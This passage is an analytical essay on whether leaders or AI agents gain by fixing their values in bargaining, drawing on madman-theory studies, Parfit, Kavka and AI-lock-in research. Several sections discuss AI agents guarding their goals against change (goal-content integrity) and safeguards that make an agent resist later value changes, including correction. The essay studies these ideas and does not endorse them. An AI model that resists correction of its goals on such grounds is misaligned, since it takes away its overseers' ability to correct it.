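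McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, also tested the effects of a reputation for madness statistically, judging leaders' reputations by the words news reports used about them. She published corrected results after an error in her measure of military power affected the original ones. The corrected results cover 62,384 cases, each pairing two leaders in one year, and 759 disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another.

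Seeming mad did not deter challengers. In an average pair, one leader had a 0.7 per cent chance of starting a dispute with the other in a given year. McManus estimates that this would rise to about 1.1 per cent if the target had a slight reputation for madness and about 6 per cent if the reputation was strong. The increase for strong reputations held up in her many alternative tests. Some of that increase may reflect the behaviour that gave these leaders their reputations, although she used reputations from the year before and allowed for each leader's recent disputes.

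A strong reputation for madness did not seem to help leaders who made threats, either. Targets responded with military action of their own in 42 per cent of disputes, and her main estimate implies about 59 per cent against a leader with such a reputation. This result is weaker than the one about deterrence, because these leaders started only about 14 of the 759 disputes and the effect disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years.

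The exception was that seeming slightly mad made the target less likely to resist if the leader had less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military power. For a leader with 20 per cent, McManus's estimates imply that it would lower the target's chance of resisting from 42 per cent to about 15 per cent. She thinks adversaries resist madmen because they cannot trust them to keep the peace afterwards. A weak state can do less harm after a concession, so its *s* in the formula above is smaller.

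These results fit only part of the model by Little and Zeitzoff, in which irrationally tough actors fight more but get better terms when they make a deal. The extra fighting is easy to see in McManus's data, but the better terms appear only for weak and slightly mad leaders.

It is less clear how much of this would apply to a ruler with fixed values, because a reputation for madness may be wrong. In McManus's main estimates, leaders with strong reputations for madness responded with force about 22 per cent of the time when challenged, compared with 42 per cent for other leaders. Challengers may have noticed that these leaders were less dangerous than they seemed, which would not happen with a ruler whose values really were fixed and visible.

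Madness can impair a person's judgement as well as change what they want. *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, describes a game of Chicken between a small car and a larger one. A drunk driver in the small car may keep going because he has not grasped how strong his opponent is. An agent with fixed values could want something extreme and still judge its opponent's strength correctly, so some of the harm that madness does might not carry over to such an agent.

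Leaders who only pretend to be mad also risk being misunderstood or disbelieved. As Lawfare recounts, Nixon raised the alert level of some nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Soviet leaders eventually noticed the alert but did not understand it, and some evidence suggests they thought it concerned their border conflict with China. Unlike the actress, who had put her demand in writing next to her angry face, Nixon left the other side to guess what his signal meant. McManus also cites research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

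Survey experiments have given the theory more support. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) reports five of them and finds that seeming mad gives a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but also does him significant harm at home, which may cancel out the advantage. Survey answers are weaker evidence about real crises than the record of disputes, but they avoid the problem that leaders earn their reputations by what they do. The harm at home would matter for a ruler with fixed values too. If his people object to being ruled by someone who cannot change his mind, they may remove him, and foreign rivals who expect this will concede less.

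### AI agents that choose their own commitments

AI agents could provide much better evidence, because researchers can control an agent's goals and run the same bargain thousands of times. So far, though, the clearest gains have come from agents that commit to actions without changing their goals.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which each agent begins every step by announcing what it proposes to do. Each agent then sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, they must carry it out; otherwise, each acts as it likes.

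The restaurant example shows why this helps. Suppose both partners propose to be honest. If both commit, each gets $20,000. If either declines, both will cheat and get $10,000 each, so both commit. Now suppose he proposes to cheat while she proposes to be honest. Committing would leave her with nothing, so she declines, they both cheat, and each gets $10,000. He therefore does better by proposing to be honest. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation (here, both partners being honest) is an equilibrium in games of this kind and is better for both players than the other equilibria.

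They also wanted agents to discover this for themselves. Each agent was trained to maximize only its own long-run reward, and learned by trial and error what to propose, when to commit and how to act if there was no joint plan. The training method also accounted for how an agent's proposal would affect how likely the other agents were to commit. In several games where individual and common interests conflict, these agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained by other methods, including agents that learned independently, agents that could sign contracts to pay each other, and agents that took advice from a mediator.

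The agents saw only the proposals and did not have to read each other's code. In one version of the training, each agent estimated how the others would behave. This avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting a rival's values. But the simulation enforced every joint plan perfectly. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to build an enforcer that both sides trusted.

A plan that needs everyone's consent also gives less advantage to whoever makes the toughest demand. Take the game in which two agents each choose between staying flexible and fixing a demand for $80 out of $100. Suppose one proposes that it will demand $80 while the other stays flexible. The other would get $20 by committing to this plan. By declining, it returns both of them to the original game, where each expects $32 if both choose at random. It declines. If both propose to stay flexible, each gets $50, so both commit.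 (An agent that was confident of getting $80 in the original game would still decline.)

The right to decline helps much less against a rival whose *values* are fixed. If the rival truly hates agreeing to less than $80, declining its plan changes nothing, because it will also insist on $80 in the original game. Either way, the flexible agent must choose between $20 and nothing. So under these rules an agent with a rigid, visible goal could still win $80 from a flexible one, while two rigid agents would decline each other's plans and both get nothing. Zhu and colleagues' agents had ordinary goals and could adjust their proposals as they learned, so their success is better evidence about narrow, conditional commitments than about fixed values. The surrogate-goal experiments came closer to a change of values, but they did not test whether the change won better terms from a rival.

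## Whether the gain is worth losing the ability to change one's mind

The students in Jena had the same values after 16 rounds as before, but someone who fixes their values has to live with them afterwards. They may do things they would once have thought foolish or wrong, and they lose the chance to correct a mistake in their original values. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about a closely related choice, in which a person gains by deliberately making themselves irrational or wicked.

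### Parfit's robber

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, returns to a case he named after Schelling in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be foolish, but giving in may not save the family, because the robber might kill them all to lower his chance of being caught. The man therefore takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer work on the man and that the man is in no state to call the police. With nothing to gain by staying or by killing anyone, the robber leaves.

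Before the robber leaves, the drugged man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Parfit was answering Gauthier, who held that it is rational to act on any disposition that it is in one's interests to have. Gauthier pointed out that the crazy acts help convince the robber that the man is irrational. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. He concludes that it was rational to take the drug but is irrational to burn the manuscripts, which is only an unwelcome side effect of a state worth being in.

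The drugged man acts against his own aims, whereas an agent that has made itself hate agreeing to less than $80 is doing what it wants when it turns down $50. The refusal is still a loss by the agent's original values, like the burnt manuscripts, and the change was worth making by those values only if the agent gains more from the bargains it wins than it loses from the ones it wrecks.

Whether the gain is worth it depends greatly on how long the change lasts. Parfit adds in a note that if the man had to choose a disposition for the rest of his life, and not just until the police arrived, he would do better to stay sane and hand over his gold.

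Another of Parfit's cases shows how a disposition can do harm after it stops being useful. Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and has made himself always carry out his threats, so that he can make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This ought to work, since threatening him is now pointless. But in a momentary lapse, the owner of the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the second man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. But he is disposed to ignore the threat, and if he does, they both die.

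Parfit argues that it would now be irrational for him to keep the disposition if he could lose it. A man with fixed values could not lose it, though a merely stubborn man might. The owner of the bomb already knew about the disposition and forgot, so better inspection would not have helped.

### Making oneself worse to prevent a disaster

Parfit's cases are about self-interest. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asks the same kind of question about morality. He imagines a government that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to kill everyone else.

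Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. If the government does not form the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is 50 million. If it does, the chance is 1 per cent, and the expected number is 2 million. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He assumes that when vast harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

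Many people would object that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls this probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it but thinks there are other strong arguments against deterrence.

Kavka's second paradox is that a good and rational leader *cannot* form the intention to retaliate. She knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and she can't overcome them by willpower or by making a pledge. The third paradox follows from the first two. If she ought to have the intention but cannot have it as she is, it may be right for her to corrupt herself. She would have to start some process, such as a programme of re-education, that she hoped would make her care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares her to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his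 classmates' habits.

Precise self-modification would make fixing one's values much easier, and Kavka's discussion suggests a reason to be uneasy about that. He compares three leaders: one who refuses to corrupt herself, one who succeeds in corrupting herself, and one who sincerely tries but fails because she is too virtuous. He thinks we are inclined to admire the third most. With a reliable way to edit values, everyone who tried would succeed, so there would be no leaders of the third kind.

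David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepts Kavka's first conclusion and sees no contradiction in it. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. But he raises a difficulty about rationality. The leader would have to implant a desire to retaliate in order to implant the intention, and retaliating would then serve a desire she really has. Lewis replies that if the new desire clashes with her other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

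That reply fits a humane leader who has added a single taste for revenge. It is less convincing if she has rewritten all her values to fit revenge. Contrary to Lewis, MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Retaliation Rationalized* that it is rational for a person to change her preferences when doing so would better serve the ones she has now, and that it is then rational to retaliate.

Who is right about the word "rational" matters little to someone deciding whether to fix their values. MacIntosh agrees with Lewis that, judged by the leader's original preferences, retaliation would only add pointless harm. Changing her preferences would not make retaliation any less harmful to the people it would kill. She has to count those deaths, weighted by their probability, when she decides whether to change her preferences.

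A leader who considers fixing her values to deter an attack has to ask how long she will need the intention to retaliate. Kavka argues that a leader who is already corrupt enough to retaliate may be wrong to reform, since she would lose the means of preventing an attack. But this reason holds only while the danger lasts. If her rival disarms, she ought to reform, and she won't be able to if she has fixed her values.

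Neither Kavka nor Lewis thinks such cases are common. Kavka thinks bluffing usually works well enough, and Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised. A threat can deter even if it only might be genuine, and whoever makes it can still change their mind.

### Why agents have reason to keep their goals

So far the reason for caution has been that adopted values lead to bad acts. Omohundro also argues that agents have reason to guard their goals, because they are more likely to achieve goals they keep. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the argument.

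The argument covers only final goals, because an agent will drop a subgoal when it learns of a better method. Bostrom suggests that keeping its goals may be even more basic to a software agent than survival, since a program that can copy itself has little need to preserve any one copy.

A strategic change of goals is an exception because an agent's goals affect how others treat it, and the agent still judges the change by its original goal. The exception justifies only as much change as is needed to influence rivals. An AI system that wants paperclips has no reason to stop caring about them if being stubborn in bargaining over steel is enough.

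Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, doubt that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They argue that an agent may do everything a goal requires until it abandons that goal, and that afterwards it is not failing to pursue anything it wants, because the goal is no longer its own. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but say that an agent that gives one up is not irrational at any moment. One objection is that the agent still has the old goal when it decides to change, and can foresee the result. That seems right for an agent that plans ahead. The dispute does not affect the case for a strategic change, since such a change is supposed to serve the old goal.

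### Two good steps to a bad result

An agent that has changed its values once will judge the next change by its new values. This ruined the paperclip agent that had allied itself with a thumbtack agent, when a stranger that loved thumbtacks and hated paperclips threatened them with war. Miller and his co-authors give no figures for the stranger's threat, so the figures in the last two rows of this table are invented. The allies' shared values count each paperclip or thumbtack as half a point.

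| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the paperclip agent's original values | Score by the shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| War with the stranger | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Surrender to the stranger | 0 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

Joining the alliance is good by the agent's original values. When the stranger arrives, the choice is between war and surrender, and by the shared values surrender is five times as good. So the agent agrees to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Had it still held its original values, it would have fought and kept 30. (Making each extra item of a kind count for less, which protected it when thumbtacks were slightly cheaper, would not save it here. If it adds the square roots of the two numbers, surrender scores about 17 and war about 11.)

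Miller and his co-authors propose a safeguard that makes the agent averse to later changes that are bad by its original values. With this safeguard, the agent compares no paperclips with 30 and refuses. A stranger that foresaw this might offer a peace that left the agent more than 30.

But the safeguard works only if resistance would save something. If the stranger is strong enough to destroy every paperclip in a war, the agent ends up with none whether it fights or surrenders. Surrender is then no worse by the agent's original values, so the agent gives in.

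The safeguard also leaves the agent's partner vulnerable. Imagine a different stranger, which loves paperclips and hates thumbtacks, and offers the paperclip agent 300 paperclips for surrendering. The offer is excellent by both the agent's original values and the shared ones, so the agent changes sides. The thumbtack agent, whose own safeguard protects thumbtacks, holds out and now has two enemies. Miller and his co-authors also consider an agent that tests each change against every set of values it has ever held, but this wouldn't help, because the paperclip agent has never held its partner's original values. The partner would be safe only if both agents protected both original goals. They would then resist either stranger together, but they would also fight wars they could have avoided by surrendering.

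A harder problem is that the safeguard also stops good changes. Suppose nobody threatens the agent, but after long reflection it comes to think that paperclips are pointless. Giving up paperclips would leave it worse off by its original values, just as surrender would, so its aversion holds it back. Its designer could make an exception for changes that result from honest reflection. A clever rival would then use arguments instead of threats, and the agent would have to tell honest reflection from manipulation while its values were in doubt. Without the exception, the safeguard protects the agent from drift by nearly fixing its original values.

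### What a mistake would cost

Being able to change one's mind can put a bargainer at a disadvantage, because a rival who can see that the bargainer is open to persuasion may offer less. Bostrom points out that in standard models of decision-making the value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But these models assume that other agents can't see into the agent's mind.

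Suppose a bargainer gets 50 by staying flexible and 80 by fixing all his values, including the ones that determine how he will use what he wins. There is some probability, *r*, that reflection would show his original values to be so mistaken that resources spent on them are worth nothing. If he is flexible, he finds this out and spends his 50 on something better, so his 50 is worth 50 whether or not he was mistaken. If his values are fixed, he spends the 80 as he always meant to, and it is worth 80 if he was right and nothing if he was wrong. Fixing pays only if

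80(1 − *r*) > 50,

which means that *r* must be below 0.375. (If he could fix only a narrow disposition to hold out for 80, he would remain free to spend it on something else.)

The limit depends on what else is true, as the next table shows. Each row makes one change to the example.

| Change to the example | Fixing pays only if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Mistaken values are worth half as much as correct ones | 75% |
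| Spending on mistaken values does as much harm as spending on correct ones does good | 19% |
| Reflection finds the mistake only half the time | 55% |
| One rival in five has also fixed a demand for 80 out of 100 | 31% |

The result depends most on how much there is to gain. A 60 per cent increase is very large; the tough seller in the sealed-bid auction gained only about 5 per cent. If she had to fix all her values to get that, doing so would be worthwhile only if the chance that they were badly mistaken was below 5 per cent.

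Few people could claim that their values are so unlikely to be mistaken that the gain justifies fixing them. Most European rulers in 1600 thought it right to punish heresy, and hardly anyone in their countries would agree today. A ruler who had fixed his values then, to keep a province, would have gone on punishing heretics for as long as he held power.

Whether he would have lost anything depends on which values we use to measure the loss. The calculation above uses his corrected values, the ones he would have reached by reflecting. The values he held in 1600 imply that a ruler who came to tolerate heretics had been led astray, and that whatever he then spent protecting them was wasted. On that view, fixed values are worth the full 80, while flexibility is worth only 50(1 − *r*), because with probability *r* he will change his mind and waste the 50.

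If *r* is one half, fixing his values is worth 40 by the corrected values, compared with 50 for leaving them open. By his present values, fixing is worth 80, compared with 25. The more likely he is to change his mind, the stronger the case against fixing by the corrected values and the stronger the case for it by the present ones. Two advisers who agree on every fact about the bargain could therefore give him opposite advice if they judge it by different values.

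Means-end reasoning does not settle which of them he should listen to. Southan and colleagues, discussing their paper, point out that an agent that believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to adopt goals that would lead to it, but that this reason comes from a moral belief, which the usual argument for keeping one's goals doesn't assume. The wish to remain open to correction has a similar source. An AI system that simply wants paperclips doesn't care whether they are worth wanting, and would see no loss in never finding out.

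Bostrom observes that we often don't know precisely what our final values are, and want our beliefs about them to change as we learn more about ourselves. Someone who wants to do whatever is really right, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason by her *present* values to count losing the ability to change her mind as a loss. People sometimes also accept changes to the values themselves. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though at the time he may not even like children.

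A believer who is certain of his faith will set *r* at zero, and he should then take the 80 by both ways of counting. But *r* is the chance that reflection *would* show him to be wrong, and he can be certain without having reflected much.

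## Whether rivalry between powerful users of AI would lead them to fix their values

Omohundro, Bostrom, and Miller and his co-authors write about AI agents that change their own goals. But a president or chief executive who uses powerful AI has several reasons not to edit his own mind to get a better bargain, even if he could.

Rivalry between powerful users of AI puts pressure on the values of their agents, but the users can keep their own values because each can use an agent that bargains harder than he does. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people might reprogram the preferences of AI agents, and that market forces will drive how companies design them. It also says that an agent's worth to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Take, for example, the game in which each side either stays flexible or fixes a demand for $80 out of $100. If every rival uses a flexible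 agent, an agent that insists on $80 earns its owner $30 more per deal than a flexible one would. The advantage falls to $15 if 30 per cent of rivals use insistent agents, and disappears at 60 per cent.

A ruler's fixed values also stop mattering to his rivals once he loses power, and living longer might not keep him in power much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A chief executive is even easier to replace, and a board can usually change the company's charter.

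He may also dislike the idea. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody might want to set up a lasting institution whose goal they could not later change. People would presumably be at least as reluctant to fix their own values permanently.

These differences would shrink if rulers became digital. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a ruler would have no successors to worry about, and his values would be much easier to edit. But any copy that changed its mind could become a rival, so he would have a reason to fix all their values. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living for ever would be enough to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often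 change a great deal. If he is right, a ruler who wanted his values to last would have to take deliberate steps to preserve them.

### When one power dominates

Miller and his co-authors expect the answer for AI agents to depend on how strong their rivals are. An agent far stronger than all the others keeps its original goals, and a ruler whom nobody can threaten would gain just as little from stubbornness.

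MacAskill adds that a world dictator would lose a reason to change, because he would not face the competition that has often forced countries, companies and ideologies to adapt. He might still choose to reflect or to give up power, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him. His values might therefore last a long time even if he did not fix them. If he did fix them, conviction would be a better explanation than bargaining with foreign powers.

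A state approaching dominance still has to worry about its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if other governments feared that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get what it wants through every kind of power, indefinitely. A government that expected the United States to use this advantage to destroy its country might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. American leaders would therefore benefit from a credible promise of restraint.

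Such a promise is hard to believe, partly because the penalties that restrain a country today may do little to deter it once it is much stronger. Its intentions can also change, since new people take office and current officials may change their minds as the country nears dominance. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and it gives rivals a reason to *want* a leader's values to be fixed.

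Fixing one American leader's values would not reassure other countries for long. Suppose the present US government is certain to show restraint, but each change of government has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in one that would not. The chance that the next five governments would all show restraint is about 59 per cent. To remove the doubt, the United States would have to fix the values of everyone who might come to power, or stop changing its government. Patell and Guest look instead at measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI systems, and controlling who can use those systems and how.

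Rivals may not need complete reassurance. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy that government. The overall danger is 10 per cent. If the government would start a war only when the danger was above 8 per cent, persuading it to lower the last figure to 30 per cent would reduce the danger to 7.5 per cent and prevent a war. The reassurance also needs to last only as long as the advantage does. Patell and Guest think restraint would be hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

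Company leaders may have to reassure foreign governments too. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. But a chief executive who fixed his values would do little to reassure foreign governments if his own government could take over the technology.

### When a few rivals remain

Miller and his co-authors expect an agent to make at least some changes to its goals if a few others are strong enough to matter to it. The strategic motive should be strongest in this case, because each side has a lot to gain from changing the others' behaviour and has few enough rivals to study them closely. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AGIs in this position fixed different definitions of bullying and later went to war.

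Two or three rival states might stay in this position for a long time if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settle other star systems. If a star system is very hard to conquer, whoever holds it can keep it for ever.

A ruler with impregnable defences has little use for a taste for revenge, because nobody can take anything from him. But the original division of the stars would matter enormously, since it would be permanent. Speed would matter most if each star went to whoever arrived first, and wealth would matter most if the stars were auctioned. Stubbornness would help only if rulers negotiated over the shares or the rules, and they would need it only until they agreed.

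Higher stakes alone also don't make fixing one's values a better gamble. In the earlier example, fixing them was worthwhile only if the chance of a complete mistake was below 37.5 per cent. That limit stays the same if the prize is a million times larger, because the loss from a mistake is also a million times larger.

### When many compete to survive

Miller and his co-authors also describe a much harsher environment, in which many agents compete for the resources they need to survive and falling slightly behind is fatal. The agents all have the same technology and do not cooperate to limit the competition.

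A story about Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, illustrates the result. A city close to famine asks him for help. He destroys its remaining food, then offers to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves most. If the winners' injuries were far from fatal, some of the losers would injure themselves a little more to take their places. So nearly everyone either accepts death or injures themselves almost fatally.

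AI agents competing for better treatment from one another would sacrifice their original goals. Suppose others treat an agent better the more weight it gives to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy. If most agents give half their weight to this, one that gives 51 per cent has an advantage, and the others have to follow. In the end, they might keep only a small percentage for their original goals. They might also end up with almost the same values as each other, although Miller and his co-authors think a mixture of aggressive and passive agents is possible too.

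This argument favours changing values over fixing them. An agent that permanently fixed the weight at 50 per cent would lose to the first one that chose 51. Competition could also put agents at a disadvantage if they guard their values too carefully. Suppose one agent's resources double every year, while another's grow by only 80 per cent a year because it keeps checking that its copies still share its values. If both start with one unit, after ten years the first has 1,024 and the second has 357. Even if no agent fixed its own values, values might eventually stop changing because the most competitive ones had won everywhere. Hanson treats this as a route to lock-in separate from a takeover by one power.

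Few states live under such pressure. They differ in technology, can make agreements, and usually survive being slightly weaker than their neighbours. Even AI agents might agree to limit how much of their original goals each gives up. Miller and his co-authors point out that such a limit would be fairly easy to police, because a change of values helps an agent only if others can see it. But an agent might cheat by showing the change to only one neighbour.

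### Rivals on the same side

MacAskill gives three examples of people who might choose to fix their beliefs or preferences. A religious zealot wants unshakeable certainty that his religion is true. A political extremist takes on an irrevocable preference for his party to show his loyalty. Others give in to social pressure to adopt a permanent horror of views that their community finds unacceptable.

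None of the three is bargaining with an enemy. The zealot acts from conviction, whether or not anyone is watching. The other two want their allies to trust them, or at least not to suspect them.

Competition for an ally's trust can be harder to resist than competition between enemies. Suppose two politicians want the same ministry, worth 100 to each. Their leader will appoint whoever is more loyal, and will choose at random if they are equally loyal. Each politician would be 30 worse off, by their original values, if they permanently fixed their loyalty to the party.

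| | Other candidate stays open-minded | Other candidate fixes loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay open-minded | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| Fix loyalty | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

Each does better by fixing loyalty, whatever the other does, so both fix it and each expects 20 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the game between two agents dividing $100 was Chicken, in which a rival's fixed demand was a reason to stay flexible.

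Loyalty can also increase by degrees. Miller and his co-authors imagine choosing between two allies, Bill, who gives 50 per cent of his concern to not betraying his friends, and Cindy, who gives 51 per cent. All else being equal, anyone would choose Cindy. A hundred people who want ten places close to a ruler may face something like the harsh competition that Miller and his co-authors describe, even if their country has only one foreign rival or none.

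This pressure falls on the followers more than on the ruler. If they fix their loyalty to him, they will follow him even when he changes his views. But if they fix it to a doctrine, he cannot abandon the doctrine without losing them, so he may be stuck with it even though nobody has altered his mind.

However, a ruler with good enough AI might not need human followers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to ensure in AI supporters than in people. If AI systems could run his army and civil service, ambitious politicians would have less to offer him and less reason to alter themselves. The pressure to do so would be greatest if people learned to edit minds while rulers still relied on human supporters.

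History gives some support to the idea that rivals at home matter more. MacAskill cites several domestic purges as evidence that leaders try to entrench their power and beliefs. Hitler crushed opposition within the Nazi Party in 1934, and Stalin purged the Communist Party during the Great Terror, which killed around a million people. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and Elizabeth I had Catholics executed. But these rulers were trying to control other people's loyalties and beliefs, so the purges provide little evidence about whether they would have fixed their own values.

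### Reasons that have nothing to do with bargaining

*AGI and Lock-in* lists several reasons why people might want a stable future, and most of them would apply even if no rival reacted. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence for its own sake. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People who are unsure what the future should look like might still want to secure good conditions for deciding. Many groups might agree to permanently ban any weapon that could destroy civilisation.

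Leaders might also want stability to survive. AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that a leader would live through far more upheaval than leaders do now. If events moved ten times faster, someone with 30 years left to live would face 300 years' worth of wars and coups at today's rate. AGI could also make societies so rich that they could easily afford stability.

These are mostly reasons to build stable *institutions*. A libertarian can support a permanent constitution and remain free to change his mind about it. He would have a reason to fix his own values only if he feared that his later self would try to undo his work. MacAskill illustrates this fear with a believer in liberal democracy who may think it reckless to risk a future fascist takeover, and a fascist who may be just as worried about liberal democracy.

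### How to tell a strategist from a believer

A person's motive for fixing a value has to be judged by what he does beforehand, because afterward he sincerely holds the value whatever his motive was. The table compares someone who wants to influence rivals, someone who acts from conviction, and someone who wants his own side to trust him.

| Before the change | Strategist | Believer | Seeker of trust |
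|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to be able to check it | Rivals | Nobody | Allies |
| What he fixes | Whatever he and his rivals dispute | What he already cares about most | Whatever his allies demand |
| Whether an enforceable treaty with rivals would do instead | Often | No | No |
| Whether he would like to change back when the rivalry ends | Yes | No | Only if his allies no longer cared |

If a powerful user of AI fixes his values, his own explanation is weak evidence of why he did it. Rivals who think he is acting strategically will look for a hidden way for him to return to his old values, so he has a reason to pretend that he sincerely believes in the new ones.

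A better test is to offer him a ban that would stop everyone from fixing their values and that everyone could verify. In the $100 game, two agents that would otherwise choose at random whether to fix a demand are both better off if neither can. A strategist who expects that kind of contest should welcome the ban, but a believer would lose something he wants for its own sake. The test can still mislead, because a strategist who is confident that his rivals will give way would also refuse the ban.

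The motives can also merge over time. MacAskill describes how a government that secures its power for ten years could use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Something similar could happen to a person's values. Suppose a ruler, to get through a negotiation, changes his values so that he cannot give up a province for the next ten years. When he decides near the end of that period whether to renew the change, he will care about the province for its own sake, and he may make the change permanent for that reason.

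### Letting AI compete while people think

One proposal for reducing this pressure is to separate competition from deliberation. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has a competent AI system that does what its owner wants. The systems earn money, gather resources and protect their owners while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to work out what they value. Only then do Alice and Bob tell the systems how to use the resources. Neither has to adopt values just because those values help them compete.

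*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to think this could work. If AI systems can pursue resources equally well whatever their final goals, people's values would give them little advantage over one another. A ruler who wanted to be kind to his neighbours could then compete as effectively as one who wanted to conquer them.

But the plan leaves Alice open to persuasion. If Bob cannot defeat her AI system, he can try to change what she wants, and her system will then serve the new wish. She might fix her values to protect herself from this. She could also avoid Bob for a while, but she would then miss any good arguments he had. Competition also sometimes corrects foolish ideas, because people who are badly wrong about the world tend to lose ground to those who are not. An AI system that shielded them from every consequence would remove this check.

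### Sharing the prize before anyone has won

Rivals may also have less reason to fight if they agree on shares while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without an agreement, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each is equally likely to win. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

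Forethought assumes that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both sides much prefer 5,000 units. The next table shows results for other odds under the same assumption.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
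|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split appeals to both sides only while each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning. As they learn more about who is ahead, the gain from an agreement tends to shrink, so both have a reason to agree early.

At even odds, each side would accept almost anything rather than gamble, which gives a ruler some reason to fix a demand for 8,000 units. But if he values each tenfold increase in resources equally, 8,000 is only slightly better than 5,000, and a breakdown would be a disaster. On these figures, he gains from fixing the demand only if he thinks the chance that his rival has done the same is below about 14 per cent. The limit was 60 per cent in the $100 example, where both sides cared only about the average amount of money.

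This is a good reason for cautious rulers to stay flexible, but it may not persuade a zealot. Someone who wants to spread his faith to as many stars as possible might value every unit equally. For him the gamble is worth about 5,000 units, so he gains almost nothing from an even split.

The main difficulty is enforcement, because the side that pulls ahead could break the agreement. A reader raised this objection to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, noting that stronger parties have often dishonoured earlier deals. This would be a strategic reason to fix a disposition to keep the agreement, which would help both sides, but the disposition would have to bind every later government too. Forethought instead considers external safeguards, such as a treaty enforced by AI, or both sides growing at the same pace so that neither could win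 by a single breach. Each side could also install AI systems that would damage that side if it broke the deal. Forethought is unsure whether such an agreement is possible but is more hopeful than not.

Both sides may also be unsure what they will want later, so Forethought suggests that they could agree on resources for perhaps 20 years at a time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the governments that signed it did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a short agreement may lead each side to race to become stronger before they renegotiate.

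Hanson would worry more about a strong enforcer. He argues that any central power able to limit competition between nations could itself freeze the world's values, and might do it far faster than competition would. Rulers who had not fixed their own values could then still lose the chance to change course. One safeguard that Forethought considers would reduce this danger. Early agreements could settle who owns resources but not how the owners use them. The United States and China could then each be sure of 5,000 units and still change their minds about what to do with them.
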